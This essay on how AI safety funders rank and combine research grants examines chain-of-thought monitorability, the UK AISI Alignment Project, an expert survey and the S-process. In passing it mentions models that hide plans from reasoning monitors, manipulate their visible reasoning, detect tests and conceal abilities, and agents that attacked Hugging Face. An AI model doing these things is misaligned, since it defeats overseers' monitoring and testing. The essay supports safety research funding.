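*Astra is hard to monitor* disputes the last step. A model could write out the harmless parts of a plan and keep the rest internal, just as a person plotting a revolution could use a notebook that the secret police will read, by writing down only the train times. This is a fair objection to relying on the text alone, but it is less of a problem for the monitors OpenAI uses, which also see the model's actions. OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 position paper, says that these monitors still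 work reliably.

### What the decline does to a ranking

Suppose the Astra results lead our funder to move 15 points of probability from world A, where reasoning stays readable, to world B, where it doesn't:

| | A at 0.60 | A at 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| P1: monitoring written reasoning | 0.300 | 0.225 |
| P2: training for faithful reasoning | 0.270 | 0.2025 |
| P3: reading internal activations | 0.2625 | 0.2625 |
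| P4: architecture-independent theory | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| P1 + P2 | 0.435 | 0.326 |
| P1 + P3 | 0.4725 | 0.420 |
| Gain from adding P2 to P1 + P3 | 0.0945 | 0.071 |
| Gain from adding P4 to P1 + P3 | 0.079 | 0.087 |

P1 and P2 each lose a quarter of their value, although nobody has learned anything new about their quality. P3 is unchanged but moves from third place to first. The best pair is still P1 and P3, so a funder with two grants wouldn't need to change anything. A funder with three would now give the last one to P4 instead of P2.

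A funder who reviews proposals one at a time could easily miss this. The reviewer of P1 might lower its score after reading about Astra, while the reviewer of P2, who hadn't read about it, left P2's score unchanged. The funder can avoid this by keeping one estimate for each shared assumption and using it for every proposal that depends on that assumption.

The example treats readability as all or nothing, but people can still read Astra's reasoning, though they now learn less from it. A funder might therefore keep the probability of world A the same and lower the chances that P1 and P2 succeed there. The effect on the ranking is similar, since both projects again lose value for the same reason.

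### Paying to keep the assumption true

Some research could make readable reasoning more likely to last. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes testing ways to preserve it during training, and training a second model to translate unreadable reasoning back into text. It also links to prediction markets on whether its assumptions will hold, which could give funders an outside estimate to compare with their own.

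The value of such work depends on everything else that the funder supports:

gain = increase in the chance of world A × (value of the funded set in A − its value in the world that A replaces)

In the four-project example, raising the chance of A by five points adds about 0.022 to the value of P1 and P3 if B and C shrink in proportion. But work on readability would probably take the points only from B, since it can't prevent a switch to an entirely different architecture. P1 and P3 have a 0.65 chance of at least one success in A and a 0.30 chance in B, so the gain would then be 0.05 × (0.65 − 0.30), or 0.0175.

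At the original probabilities, the same money would add 0.0945 if it went to P2, more than five times as much. Even eliminating world B would add only 0.0875. A funder with a small and varied portfolio should therefore prefer the ordinary project.

This reverses once enough projects depend on the assumption. Suppose the funder backs only monitors like P1, each with a 0.50 chance of success in A, and needs only one to work. With two already funded, a third adds 0.075 and the five-point increase adds 0.0375. With three funded, a fourth adds 0.0375 and the increase adds about 0.044. Each new monitor adds less than the last, while preserving the conditions they all need becomes slightly more valuable. If payoffs add up instead, new monitors keep their value, and the five-point increase is worth more than another monitor only when more than 12 are already funded.

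When valuing work that keeps models' reasoning readable, the funder should count all the projects it would protect, including those that other people have paid for. Laboratories already rely on readable reasoning. Kahn notes that reading the models' reasoning was one of the few ways investigators could piece together how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face. A funder with no monitors in its own portfolio could therefore still have good reason to pay for this work.

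The five points are the hardest number to estimate because they depend on why Astra became harder to monitor, and people disagree about that. Korbak attributes the drop in monitorability to a jump in intelligence, not to architecture or direct pressure on the reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that intelligence explains much of it, but argues that the drop is too large to fit the earlier trend. The paper's other suspected causes are recurrent depth and pretraining data that describe how laboratories monitor their models.

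*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gives three reasons why OpenAI can rely less and less on monitoring written reasoning. Models increasingly mix reasoning with messages and tool use, which developers do have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without written reasoning.

If design choices are the cause, an agreement between companies might help. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting nonprofit, has urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. Korbak and colleagues had already recommended that developers publish monitorability results and consider them when deciding what to train and release. With such an agreement in place, research on measurement would make world A more likely, as well as helping funders estimate how likely it is.

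If intelligence is the cause, a standard that restricts architectures won't be enough. Pachocki hopes to combine monitoring of text with monitoring of activations. A project like that is closer to P3 than to P1, because it could still work if the text became less informative.

Research can also make a shared assumption less likely to hold. P2 trains models to write faithful reasoning, but it could teach them to write misleading text if it rewards reasoning that looks faithful. In the example, P2 adds 0.135 to P1, but that gain disappears if P2 lowers the chance of world A by about 19 percentage points. Korbak and colleagues think some forms of supervising readable reasoning could make models much better aligned. They don't conclude that developers should protect it unconditionally, because doing so might rule out those forms of supervision.

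### How much to bet on the current paradigm

One argument for concentrating on today's paradigm is that researchers can test their ideas now. Pachocki writes that the concrete progress on alignment and monitoring has been closely tied to general AI progress. Learning from human feedback was key to the early AI assistants, and advances in reasoning models made it possible to monitor reasoning.

The other argument is that if very capable AI arrives by 2030, a new paradigm has only a few years to appear, mature and overtake the existing one. Pachocki expects the next few years to bring jumps in capability at least as large as the recent ones if AI development stays on its current path.

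Suppose a funder thinks such AI is equally likely to arrive in 2030 or 2045, and puts the chance of an entirely new architecture at 5% in the first case and 25% in the second. The average is 15%, the probability of world C in the example. Grants made in the 2030s can still help if AI arrives in 2045 but would be too late if it arrives in 2030, so for work that could wait, the funder should use a figure closer to 5% when allocating money today.

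Theoretical research often has to start early, because it may take many years to produce anything useful. Google DeepMind leaves this research out of its main plan but still considers it worth funding, giving agent foundations (the theory of how goal-directed systems reason and act) and formal methods as examples. An outside funder has more reason to support this work than a laboratory that needs methods ready for its next model.

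The first argument against concentrating on this research is the rising cost of the current approach. Google DeepMind concedes that this strengthens the incentive to find a cheaper one, and that history contains many paradigm shifts. Looped designs like Astra's are an early sign of that incentive. Kahn reports that studies have found they can match standard Transformers with 50% to 90% less computing power, and that business customers are complaining about their bills. Several safety experts told him that they expected other companies to copy OpenAI and go further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Kokotajlo likewise told Pachocki that others might do so "even if OpenAI doesn't go further".

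Short timelines may also be weaker evidence than they seem that today's paradigm will last. If AI systems take over much of AI research, as both Google DeepMind and Pachocki think possible, a few years could produce as many new ideas as a few decades do now, and some might be new architectures. The funder's 5% would then be too low, because of the same automation that made 2030 seem plausible.

These objections are much stronger against readable reasoning than against the paradigm as a whole. The systems that Google DeepMind says would violate its first assumption, such as emulations of human brains or AI that makes little use of learning, are far from today's AI. A looped Transformer is still a large neural network that learns from data, so projects like P3 would probably need some adapting, but they wouldn't have to start again. A funder can therefore agree with Google DeepMind that the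 paradigm will last and still decide to fund work on reading activations next, rather than another monitor of written reasoning.

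## The UK's Alignment Project: scoring proposals one at a time

A funder with hundreds of applications needs a quick way to compare them, and a common one is to publish a list of criteria and score every proposal against it. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation within the British government, does this for the Alignment Project, which funds research on alignment and AI control. Control means preventing harm from AI systems that may try to cause it.

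UK AISI launched the fund on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million, according to UK AISI's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). That was a lot of money for this kind of work. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy had funded around $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. (The $168 million mentioned earlier for 2024 covers a broader category.)

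The first backers included public bodies such as Canada's AI Safety Institute and the British research funder ARIA, two companies (Amazon Web Services and Anthropic), and private funds such as Schmidt Sciences. Six more backers, including OpenAI and Microsoft, joined in February 2026, bringing total funding to £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Most grants are between £50,000 and £1 million, and the average for the 60 projects is about £450,000. Recipients can also get computing time and advice from UK AISI's researchers.

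### How UK AISI chose the projects

Applicants first sent in an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and timing, and 200 on the budget. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gives five criteria for this stage:

| Criterion | What the applicant has to show |
|---|---|
| Relevance | A well-defined problem that fits the fund's aims, preferably one of its research priorities |
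| Feasibility | Clear objectives and a realistic way to reach them on time and within budget |
| Innovation | A new approach that goes beyond incremental improvement |
| Actionability | Tangible outputs and a plan for getting them used |
| Team and resources | The right expertise and a well-justified budget |

A proposal had to pass all five criteria, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). An excellent idea would therefore fail if the team seemed unlikely to deliver it, however well the proposal did on the other four.

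The Alignment Project received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI's research sponsors, who are experts in the relevant areas, reviewed the eligible ones, and 101 made the shortlist. Each shortlisted applicant then worked with a sponsor for about four weeks to improve the research plan, budget and explanation of how the project would make a difference.

UK AISI kept the sponsors off the panel that assessed the full proposals, to avoid advocacy bias. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed them instead, and any backer could also score proposals by its own criteria. About one application in eight passed the first stage, and three in five of those succeeded at the second, which left 60 funded projects.

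### What the criteria leave out

A reviewer could apply all five criteria to a proposal without having seen any other proposal. Innovation and relevance involve comparing it with existing research, which catches some duplication. For example, a proposal for another standard monitor of written reasoning would probably look incremental. But two equally novel monitors would both pass, even though both would stop working if reasoning became unreadable.

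UK AISI's few rules connecting one application to another were administrative. It would reject an exact copy of an earlier proposal, and an applicant who won two grants had to show that the team could carry out both projects.

This matters more for a fund with 60 grants than for one with two. Suppose there is an 85% chance that AI systems will descend from today's and a 15% chance that they will have an entirely different architecture. Every project has a 5% chance of success in the world it suits and none in the other, and one success is enough. (These numbers are invented, apart from the 60 grants.)

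| How the fund divides 60 grants | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 60 for systems like today's | 0.811 |
| 57 for systems like today's, 3 for a different architecture | 0.826 |
| 47 for systems like today's, 13 for a different architecture | 0.847 |

The last row shows the best possible division. Scoring each project on its own would produce the first row, because a project for systems like today's has an expected payoff of 0.0425 and a project for a different architecture only 0.0075. But once the fund has backed 59 projects for systems like today's, another one adds only 0.002, while the first project for a different architecture adds the full 0.0075.

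UK AISI's criteria don't produce a standalone ranking in this sense, because reviewers don't have to estimate how likely a project's world is. A good proposal for an unlikely architecture can meet all five criteria. It may score lower on actionability, since UK AISI asks applicants to consider the needs of industry and regulators, who mostly deal with today's systems. Apart from that, the mix of funded projects should roughly match the mix of good applications. If one good application in 20 is for a different architecture, the fund will end up near the middle row by accident.

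Dasgupta and Maskin argue that researchers choose projects too similar to each other's. This suggests that the applications a fund receives will also be too similar, and that even a fund that applies its criteria fairly would pass this bias on to the projects it supports.

The moderation board might have corrected for this, but it could choose only from the 101 proposals that had passed the first stage. If only five of those had been for a different architecture, the board could not have funded 13 such proposals.

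During the application period, someone asked UK AISI how the board would balance projects with immediate impact against those with longer-term effects. UK AISI replied that it would consider both and favoured neither, and that it had no preference between theoretical and empirical studies. This is fair to applicants, but it doesn't necessarily produce a balanced set of projects. If nine tenths of the strong proposals promise immediate results, about nine tenths of the grants will go to projects of that kind.

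UK AISI's *How to apply* asks applicants to address the same five criteria in their full applications and states that the panel will use "pre-defined selection criteria", but it gives no separate list for the second stage. Neither the guidance nor the announcement of the awards explains how reviewers combined their scores, whether the board compared proposals with each other, or which backers used their own criteria. The board may have discussed the overall mix at length.

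Such a discussion would be easier if applicants also stated on the application form what kind of AI system their result would work on and what would make it useless. The board could then look for clusters among the proposals near the cut-off, where reviewers' scores are least decisive. Nobody would have to put a probability on a world, although a rough one would help the board decide how many grants each cluster should get.

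### Do different fields make different assumptions?

UK AISI tried to attract varied research mainly through its call for proposals. Its *Our priority research areas* sorts the research questions by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. The topics range from computational complexity theory and cryptography to economics and cognitive science. Some areas are covered in much more detail than others, which UK AISI attributes mainly to what its staff and collaborators have worked on so far.

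The choice of expert advisers also affects the mix of projects, because they guide the fund's research focus. According to UK AISI, two of the seven advisers, the computer scientists Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, praise the fund for seeking provable guarantees of alignment. The laboratories publish very little work of this kind, so a fund that attracts it probably adds research they would not have done.

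A wide range of fields may not protect the fund against a shared failure if the projects make the same assumptions about AI. UK AISI's announcement describes three of the 60 projects, and the ELLIS Institute (2026), a German research institute, describes a fourth. We can classify these four by whether their main results would still be usable if another paradigm replaced the current one.

| Project | Field | Needs the current paradigm? |
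|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI (LawZero) | Machine learning | No, but somebody has to build the new kind of system it proposes |
| Rules and incentives for AI systems (Bergemann, Morris and colleagues) | Economics | No |
| More predictable training (Silverstein and Ganguli) | Optimisation | Yes |
| Models that notice when someone is testing them (ELLIS Institute) | Machine learning | Yes |

LawZero wants to build Scientist AI, a system with two components that communicate in natural language, one proposing hypotheses and the other checking them. Dung and Mai attributed few failure modes to this design apart from its safety tax. Developers would have to abandon their usual approach to adopt it, so the project is a bet that they will change direction. Whether Scientist AI falls outside the current paradigm depends on how we define that paradigm. It might fit within Google DeepMind's broader definition,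 since it also learns from large amounts of data.

The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences, and how designers could shape that behaviour by choosing what the system remembers. Their models should apply to any system that responds to information and has a memory its designers control, whatever its architecture.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a neural network during training. Today's optimisers make it hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. Theirs follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training away from misaligned solutions. They will also test a change to the attention blocks of a Transformer. This part of the work depends even more closely on today's designs.

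The ELLIS Institute's team wants to measure and reduce *test awareness*, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. It plans to release benchmarks, methods for probing and steering a model's internals, and recipes for deliberately training test-aware models. The general ideas may apply to other architectures, but most of these tools would not.

In this small group, you can't tell what a project assumes from its field. LawZero and the ELLIS Institute both work in machine learning, but only the ELLIS Institute's project depends on the current paradigm continuing. Silverstein and Ganguli's project has little in common with the test-awareness project, but both would lose most of their value in the same world. UK AISI picked its three examples to show the range of the portfolio, so the even split in the table isn't a good estimate for all 60.

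Projects in different fields can also share a narrower assumption. A complexity theorist might prove that honest arguments win debates between AI systems, while a psychologist studies how well people judge such debates. Neither project would help if developers never used debate to train or check their systems.

But this pair may also be complements, because a proof about debate is of little use if the people judging the debate make too many mistakes. UK AISI says it involves many fields because substantial breakthroughs require a multidisciplinary effort, with ideas and tools from different fields applied to the same questions. That reason is closer to complementarity than to hedging. If it is right, the fund should want some of its projects to share an assumption so that their results can be used together, even though such projects are a poorer hedge.

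### Why OpenAI gave money

OpenAI describes its contribution to the Alignment Project as a hedge. In February 2026 it gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), a fifth of the fund's total. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that progress towards very general AI may depend on breakthroughs that change which alignment methods are useful. OpenAI therefore wants to fund work that would stay useful if today's leading methods can't keep up with more capable AI. In that case, it argues, the field would especially need foundational, conceptual and "uncorrelated" work from people outside the laboratories.

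This is reasoning about marginal contributions. OpenAI's own alignment researchers concentrate on methods that scale with AI capabilities and on work that needs its most advanced models and a lot of computing power. Another project of that kind would add less than one that still works when those methods fail. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, similarly called for independent teams to test different assumptions in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

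However, OpenAI did not choose projects on this basis. It says its money does not influence selection but lets UK AISI fund more of the projects it has already vetted. At the average grant size, £5.6 million pays for about 12 projects. None of UK AISI's five criteria would favour an uncorrelated project among those 12 over one that depends on today's methods.

The grant may still achieve some of what OpenAI wants. A call addressed to economists and complexity theorists will probably attract work that is less correlated with OpenAI's own than whatever OpenAI would have funded internally. OpenAI could have pursued this more directly by earmarking the money for research that doesn't depend on today's methods, but that would have given an AI company influence over a public programme that studies the risks of its products. Leaving the choice to UK AISI seems reasonable because it protects the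 programme's independence. UK AISI could have acted on OpenAI's argument itself by reserving some grants for such research.

### No second round so far

When the government announced the awards in February 2026, it promised a second round for the summer. UK AISI's website still gave that date in March. By August, UK AISI had written in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason there.

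A second round would have let UK AISI decide what was missing from the 60 projects and use newer evidence. About seven months after it announced its awards, GPT-6 Astra was released, and its reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. A funder that spends everything in one round can't move money in response to such evidence.

UK AISI keeps some control after making an award. It pays monthly in arrears, requires recipients to report on their milestones, and can end the funding after a formal review if a project can't be completed. But milestones measure whether a team is doing what it promised, so a project can meet all of them even after the assumption behind it has failed.

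### Ranking research areas by survey

A funder could also ask experts which research areas are most promising and fund the top ones. Between December 2024 and March 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, ran the most detailed survey of this kind. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) reports how 53 experts rated parts of a list of 105 research areas.

Respondents rated each area from 1 to 5 by how strongly they agreed with two statements. For importance, the statement was that solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning over 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. For tractability, it was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. The score for each area is

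promise = average importance × average tractability

so the maximum is 25. These were the six highest:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
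| Monitoring AI agents based on language models | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| Testing for hacking abilities | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
| Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 | 16 |

A single rating can change the order. If one of the three people who gave the top-ranked area the maximum 5 for importance had given it a 4, it would have scored 19.83 and come third. O'Brien and colleagues left out 29 areas with too few ratings and describe the results as directional.

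The areas are also hard to compare because the people who work on each one probably supplied most of its ratings. The survey team mainly invited researchers who had written important papers in each area, and asked respondents to rate only subjects they knew well. Part of the difference between the scores for monitoring and for chemical and biological testing, for example, may come from how optimistic each group is about its own work. Respondents also rated how strongly they agreed that an area would reduce risk significantly, so someone certain of this would give it a 5 whether they expected a moderate or an enormous reduction.

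According to the instructions, the survey was about advanced AI systems, primarily large language models. One of the 20 categories covered safety in other kinds of system. Respondents received no further description of future AI, such as when it would arrive or whether people could read its reasoning.

Neither statement refers to the chance that a solution will be usable. When rating importance, respondents had to assume that researchers had solved the problem and that developers had applied the solution. Someone who expects readable reasoning to disappear could therefore still give a method for checking written reasoning full marks for importance. Tractability is about progress in the next two years, so the method could also score well on it and become useless in the third. In terms of the four-project example, the promise score leaves out the probabilities of the worlds.

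Even with perfect ratings, a funder couldn't tell from the list which areas to fund together. Six of the top ten are about testing AI systems for dangerous abilities, and their results could all mislead if models learn to recognise tests and hide what they can do. The sixth area on the list includes research on this problem. That research is worth more when people do more testing, but the area's score stays the same. For example, if hidden abilities would spoil five kinds of test equally, a solution is worth five times as much when all five are in use as when only one is.

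Three of the top 11 areas concern interactions between several AI systems, so their value depends on how widely people use such groups of systems. A funder that worked down the list would back all three without deciding how much of its budget to bet on wide use.

A ranking by promise can miss the value of iterated amplification. Its average ratings were 4.00 for importance and 3.22 for tractability, which gives a promise score of about 13, too low for the top 15. In Dung and Mai's table, it was one of the two techniques that covered most of the failures shared by the three common techniques. The survey's respondents may be right that $10 million wouldn't achieve much. But a funder that already supports those three should also count the protection iterated amplification adds, which the promise score leaves out.

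Which projects to fund first also depends on the size of the budget. Controlling access to a model's internal parameters scored 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability, possibly because securing large computer systems is expensive. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that funders with less than $10 million start with testing, oversight tools and research on groups of AI systems, and that larger, longer programmes take on security. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* likewise found, in its own survey of the security field, that many of the most important priorities were among the hardest to carry out.

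A follow-up survey could ask how important one area would be if researchers had already solved another. The 105 areas form 5,460 pairs, which is far too many to ask about, but the top 15 form only 105 pairs. Asking respondents what would make the work in each area useless, and then looking for repeated answers, would be easier still.

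## The Survival and Flourishing Fund: combining several judges' value curves

O'Brien and colleagues averaged their experts' ratings, so a research area that one expert loved and two dismissed would rank low. The Survival and Flourishing Fund instead lets each expert direct a share of the money. Its main funder is Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic. He has helped direct about $150 million to more than 300 projects through the fund, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026). Only part of that money is for AI safety research, because the fund also supports other areas such as policy work and biosecurity.

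The fund calls its method the *S-process*, where S stands for simulation. Andrew Critch, Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed it, according to the fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*.

### From applications to grants

An application normally needs a small early grant before it can enter the main review. About 40 people called speculators make these grants (Shapira, 2026, *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*). The main reviewers, called recommenders, must at least skim every application that received a speculator's grant. For each application they evaluate properly, they write a note and draw a curve showing how much good each further dollar would do.

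In the 2021 round, recommenders drew each curve by setting three numbers. Two of them define a straight line:

value of the next dollar = v × (1 − x/L)

where v is the value of the first dollar, x is the amount the applicant has already received in the round, and L is the amount beyond which more money would be useless. The third number bends the line.

This form rewarded applicants for asking for more money. Suppose an applicant has a good plan for $200,000. If L is $200,000, the last dollars of the plan are valued at almost nothing. If the applicant can name some use for another $200,000, L becomes $400,000 and those same dollars are valued at half as much as the first dollar. Recommenders could only partly correct for this with the third number.

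The software helps recommenders find where they disagree. They meet several times to discuss these disagreements and revise their curves until the last meeting. In 2021 they could also draw a curve for saving money for a later round. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values deferring to each one on each additional dollar.

The software then simulates how the money would be spent. In 2021, simulated recommenders took turns giving $1,000 to whichever project was highest on their own curves, until the money ran out. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the same turn-taking. At the end, each recommender values the next dollar about equally at every project they are still funding, and no more highly at any other project. Only the order of a recommender's values matters, so a recommender who multiplied them all by ten would gain nothing.

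Lightcone Commons is a new platform that uses the S-process with many funders. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, gives an example of how two funders share a cost. One wants to give a project up to $100,000 and the other up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 in proportion to their total budgets, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000. With equal budgets, the first would pay $50,000 and the second $100,000.

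Tallinn can make final adjustments before deciding what to give. The 2025 figures below come from Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), and the 2026 estimates from *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, in millions of dollars:

| Who recommends the grants | 2025 estimate | 2025 recommended | 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track (6 recommenders) | 6–12 | 14.97 | 10–20 |
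| Freedom Track (3) | 2–4 | 13.99 | 2–4 |
| Fairness Track (3) | 2–4 | 1.80 | 2–4 |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | – | 3.58 | – |
| Three themed rounds | – | – | 6–12 |
| Total | 10–20 | 34.33 | 20–40 |

The Synthetic Mean Recommender is a simulated judge whose curves are the average of the other judges' curves. The themed rounds cover climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, and each round has its own recommenders.

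The 2026 estimates may be too low. In 2024, the fund first estimated that it would distribute $5–15 million and later expected to distribute $19.86 million, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. Shapira, a recommender in the 2026 Main Track, says a dozen recommenders each direct roughly $3–4 million, which would total at least $36 million before counting the themed rounds.

### Why one enthusiast can be enough

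The fund says its process generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that all of them would like to fund. To see why, suppose two recommenders direct $1 million each, and three projects can each use $1 million. The first recommender expects AI models to keep writing readable reasoning, and the second expects them to stop. (The numbers are invented.)

| Project | Value to first recommender | Value to second | Average |
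|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor for written reasoning | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Tool for reading activations | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Under the S-process, each recommender pays for their favourite, and the tests get nothing. A funder who averaged the values would pay for the tests first and then for one of the other two.

The S-process has covered both possibilities here without anyone estimating how likely readable reasoning is to last. Tallinn only has to decide how much to defer to each recommender, which has a similar effect to assigning a probability to each recommender's view of the future.

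Whether this is the better choice depends on how the projects' payoffs combine. Suppose each recommender is equally likely to be right. If payoffs add up, the two favourites are worth 10 whoever is right, while the tests and one favourite are worth 16 or 6, an average of 11. If only the best funded project counts, the two favourites are still worth 10, but the tests and one favourite average 8. The S-process therefore suits a funder who thinks one working method would be enough, while a funder who expects payoffs to add up should average the recommenders' values.

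The 2025 grants show the same tendency. About a third of the 88 grants on the fund's list came from a single track. Principles of Intelligence, a research organisation, received just over $1 million, about 99% of it from the Freedom Track. The biotechnology company Ovelle Bio received a recommendation for $667,000 even though at least two recommenders publicly disendorsed it.

Projects with broad support can still do well, partly because of the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which supplied $676,000 of FAR.AI's $919,000. These splits show who paid, which differs slightly from who liked the project, because a recommender stops paying once others have covered everything that recommender would have given.

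Enthusiasm also matters less when there is plenty of money. In 2021 the recommenders struggled to find enough good projects, so an applicant often needed only to convince one of them that a grant was better than saving the money. By 2026, Mowshowitz would have been happy for his choices to receive far more than the round had available. When money is that short, a project that everyone finds merely acceptable is more likely to miss out.

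### A curve can't depend on other grants

Recommenders provide one curve per application. Each curve accounts for money the same applicant receives from other recommenders, so two people who like the same project won't accidentally fund it twice. But it can't account for how grants to other applicants change the project's value.

Suppose a recommender thinks the first million dollars would be worth 10 at project X, 9 at Y and 6 at Z, and that none could use a second million. With a budget of two million, following the separate curves would mean funding X and Y. But X and Y rest on the same assumption about future AI and would do much the same job, so funding X halves Y's value to 4.5, while Z, which is unrelated to either, is still worth 6.

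| Pair | Sum of the separate curves | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| X + Y | 19 | 14.5 |
| X + Z | 16 | 16 |
| Y + Z | 15 | 15 |

The recommender should fund X and Z. X and Y is the worst of the three pairs, even though it looks best on the separate curves. It would be the right choice if funding X reduced Y's value by less than a third.

A recommender who notices the overlap can correct for it by hand, lowering the curve for Y to 4.5 so that the software picks X and Z. Other recommenders might point out the overlap in discussion, and Tallinn could move the money himself at the end.

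But the lower curve for Y is right only if X is funded. Suppose there is a fourth project, W, worth 5, and X drops out. The software would choose Z and W, worth 11 together, even though Y and Z would be worth 15. The recommender would have to remember to raise Y's curve again, which they can't do after the last meeting.

Two recommenders can also both correct for the same overlap when only one of them should. Suppose one was going to fund X and the other Y. If each halves the value of their own favourite, X falls to 5 and Y to 4.5, and both recommenders now put Z first.

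Adjusting the curves by hand is particularly hard when nobody knows how much money each recommender will direct. In 2025, the Freedom Track's three recommenders directed more than three times the upper estimate for their track. A Main Track recommender who had used that estimate to lower some curves, allowing for what the Freedom Track could afford, would have planned for the wrong set of grants.

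The fund has also reused curves with larger budgets. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports separate reruns of the 2025 simulation with an extra $5 million and an extra $15 million, to show other donors where their money might help. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have received an extra $220,000 in the first case and $1.21 million in the second. This is useful advice, but dozens of organisations get more money in these simulations, and no organisation's curves change in response to the extra grants to others.

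Time is probably the tightest limit on repairs. According to Mowshowitz, recommenders are supposed to spend 30 hours on a round, and in 2026 they had over 200 applications, which leaves less than nine minutes for each, including meetings. He spent longer than required and still found it impossible to keep so many applications in his head. Two hundred applications form 19,900 pairs, so recommenders will probably notice overlaps only between projects they already know well.

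He also reports that a single marginal value had to reflect many conflicting considerations, and he doesn't know how to avoid this. Adding a correction for overlap makes this worse. Unless the note explains a low curve for Y, a reader can't tell whether the recommender thinks Y is a weak project or a strong one that duplicates X.

A better fix would let recommenders link two curves, for example by halving Y's curve if X is funded. The turn-taking rule is already a form of greedy selection, so it could use such links without much change. Once X was funded, the software would lower Y's curve and move on to Z. If X dropped out, Y's curve would go back up automatically. Recommenders would need links only for the strongest overlaps among projects likely to be funded. Greedy selection would still miss complements, so recommenders would have to give each complementary pair a single curve.

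### Do the recommenders share beliefs?

The S-process spreads money across projects that rest on different assumptions only if the recommenders' own assumptions differ. In the earlier example, if both recommenders had expected readable reasoning to last, neither would have funded the tool that reads activations.

Suppose each of twelve recommenders has a 20% chance of recognising the merit of an unusual project. The chance that at least one of them does is 93% if they judge independently and 20% if they all think alike. Independence also makes it more likely that a bad project gets funded. If each recommender has a 10% chance of badly overrating a worthless project, the chance that somebody funds it is 72% if they judge independently and 10% if they all think alike.

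This is a good trade-off for most research, because a bad grant that only one recommender supports wastes part of one budget, while an unusual project that everyone else missed may be the only one that works. It is worse for projects that could do harm, since a recommender can publicly disendorse a grant but can't block it.

Tallinn tries to get a range of views. In 2021 he chose the final group partly at random from a list of candidates, aiming for varied perspectives and a mix of new and returning recommenders. Habryka says Tallinn recruits people he respects who see the world quite differently, and gives them a lot of freedom. But because Tallinn picks people he respects, they may well have more in common with each other than with the field as a whole.

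The 2021 round suggests that discussion doesn't easily change shared beliefs. Most of the recommenders thought in the terms of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways of doing good, and most of the money went to organisations openly associated with it. Two recommenders had serious doubts about the movement's approach. Their arguments changed some of the others' decisions, but they mostly failed to convey their more basic points.

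The separate tracks are a more deliberate attempt at diversity. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks*, the fund created them in 2024 because a consensus between left and right can under-represent values that only one side champions, even if everyone would benefit from them. The freedom and fairness tracks therefore each have recommenders who strongly support that track's value.

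Recommenders in every track can consider any eligible application, and in 2025 they often funded projects outside their own track. The Freedom Track's recommenders directed $13.99 million, but applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million from all the recommenders together.

Diversity of values also differs from diversity of beliefs about AI. Two people who disagree about whether freedom or fairness matters more may both assume that future AI systems will be language models. To hedge directly against that assumption, Tallinn could set up a small track for recommenders who expect a different architecture. To decide how much money they should direct, he would have to judge how likely they are to be right and how good the available projects are.

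Recommenders also influence each other without discussion. According to Shapira, an early grant from a speculator helps an application in the main review because it suggests that someone knowledgeable found the project promising. Some people are both speculators and recommenders, including Zvi Mowshowitz, who was a recommender for the fourth time in 2026. Successful speculators can earn bigger budgets for later rounds. If success means recommenders later fund the same projects, speculators have a reason to predict recommenders' tastes instead of using their own judgement.

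Lack of time may make this influence stronger. Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, writes that he couldn't seriously investigate every promising application and inevitably relied heavily on heuristics. An earlier grant from a respected speculator is an obvious heuristic, and if several recommenders use it, they will tend to make the same mistakes.

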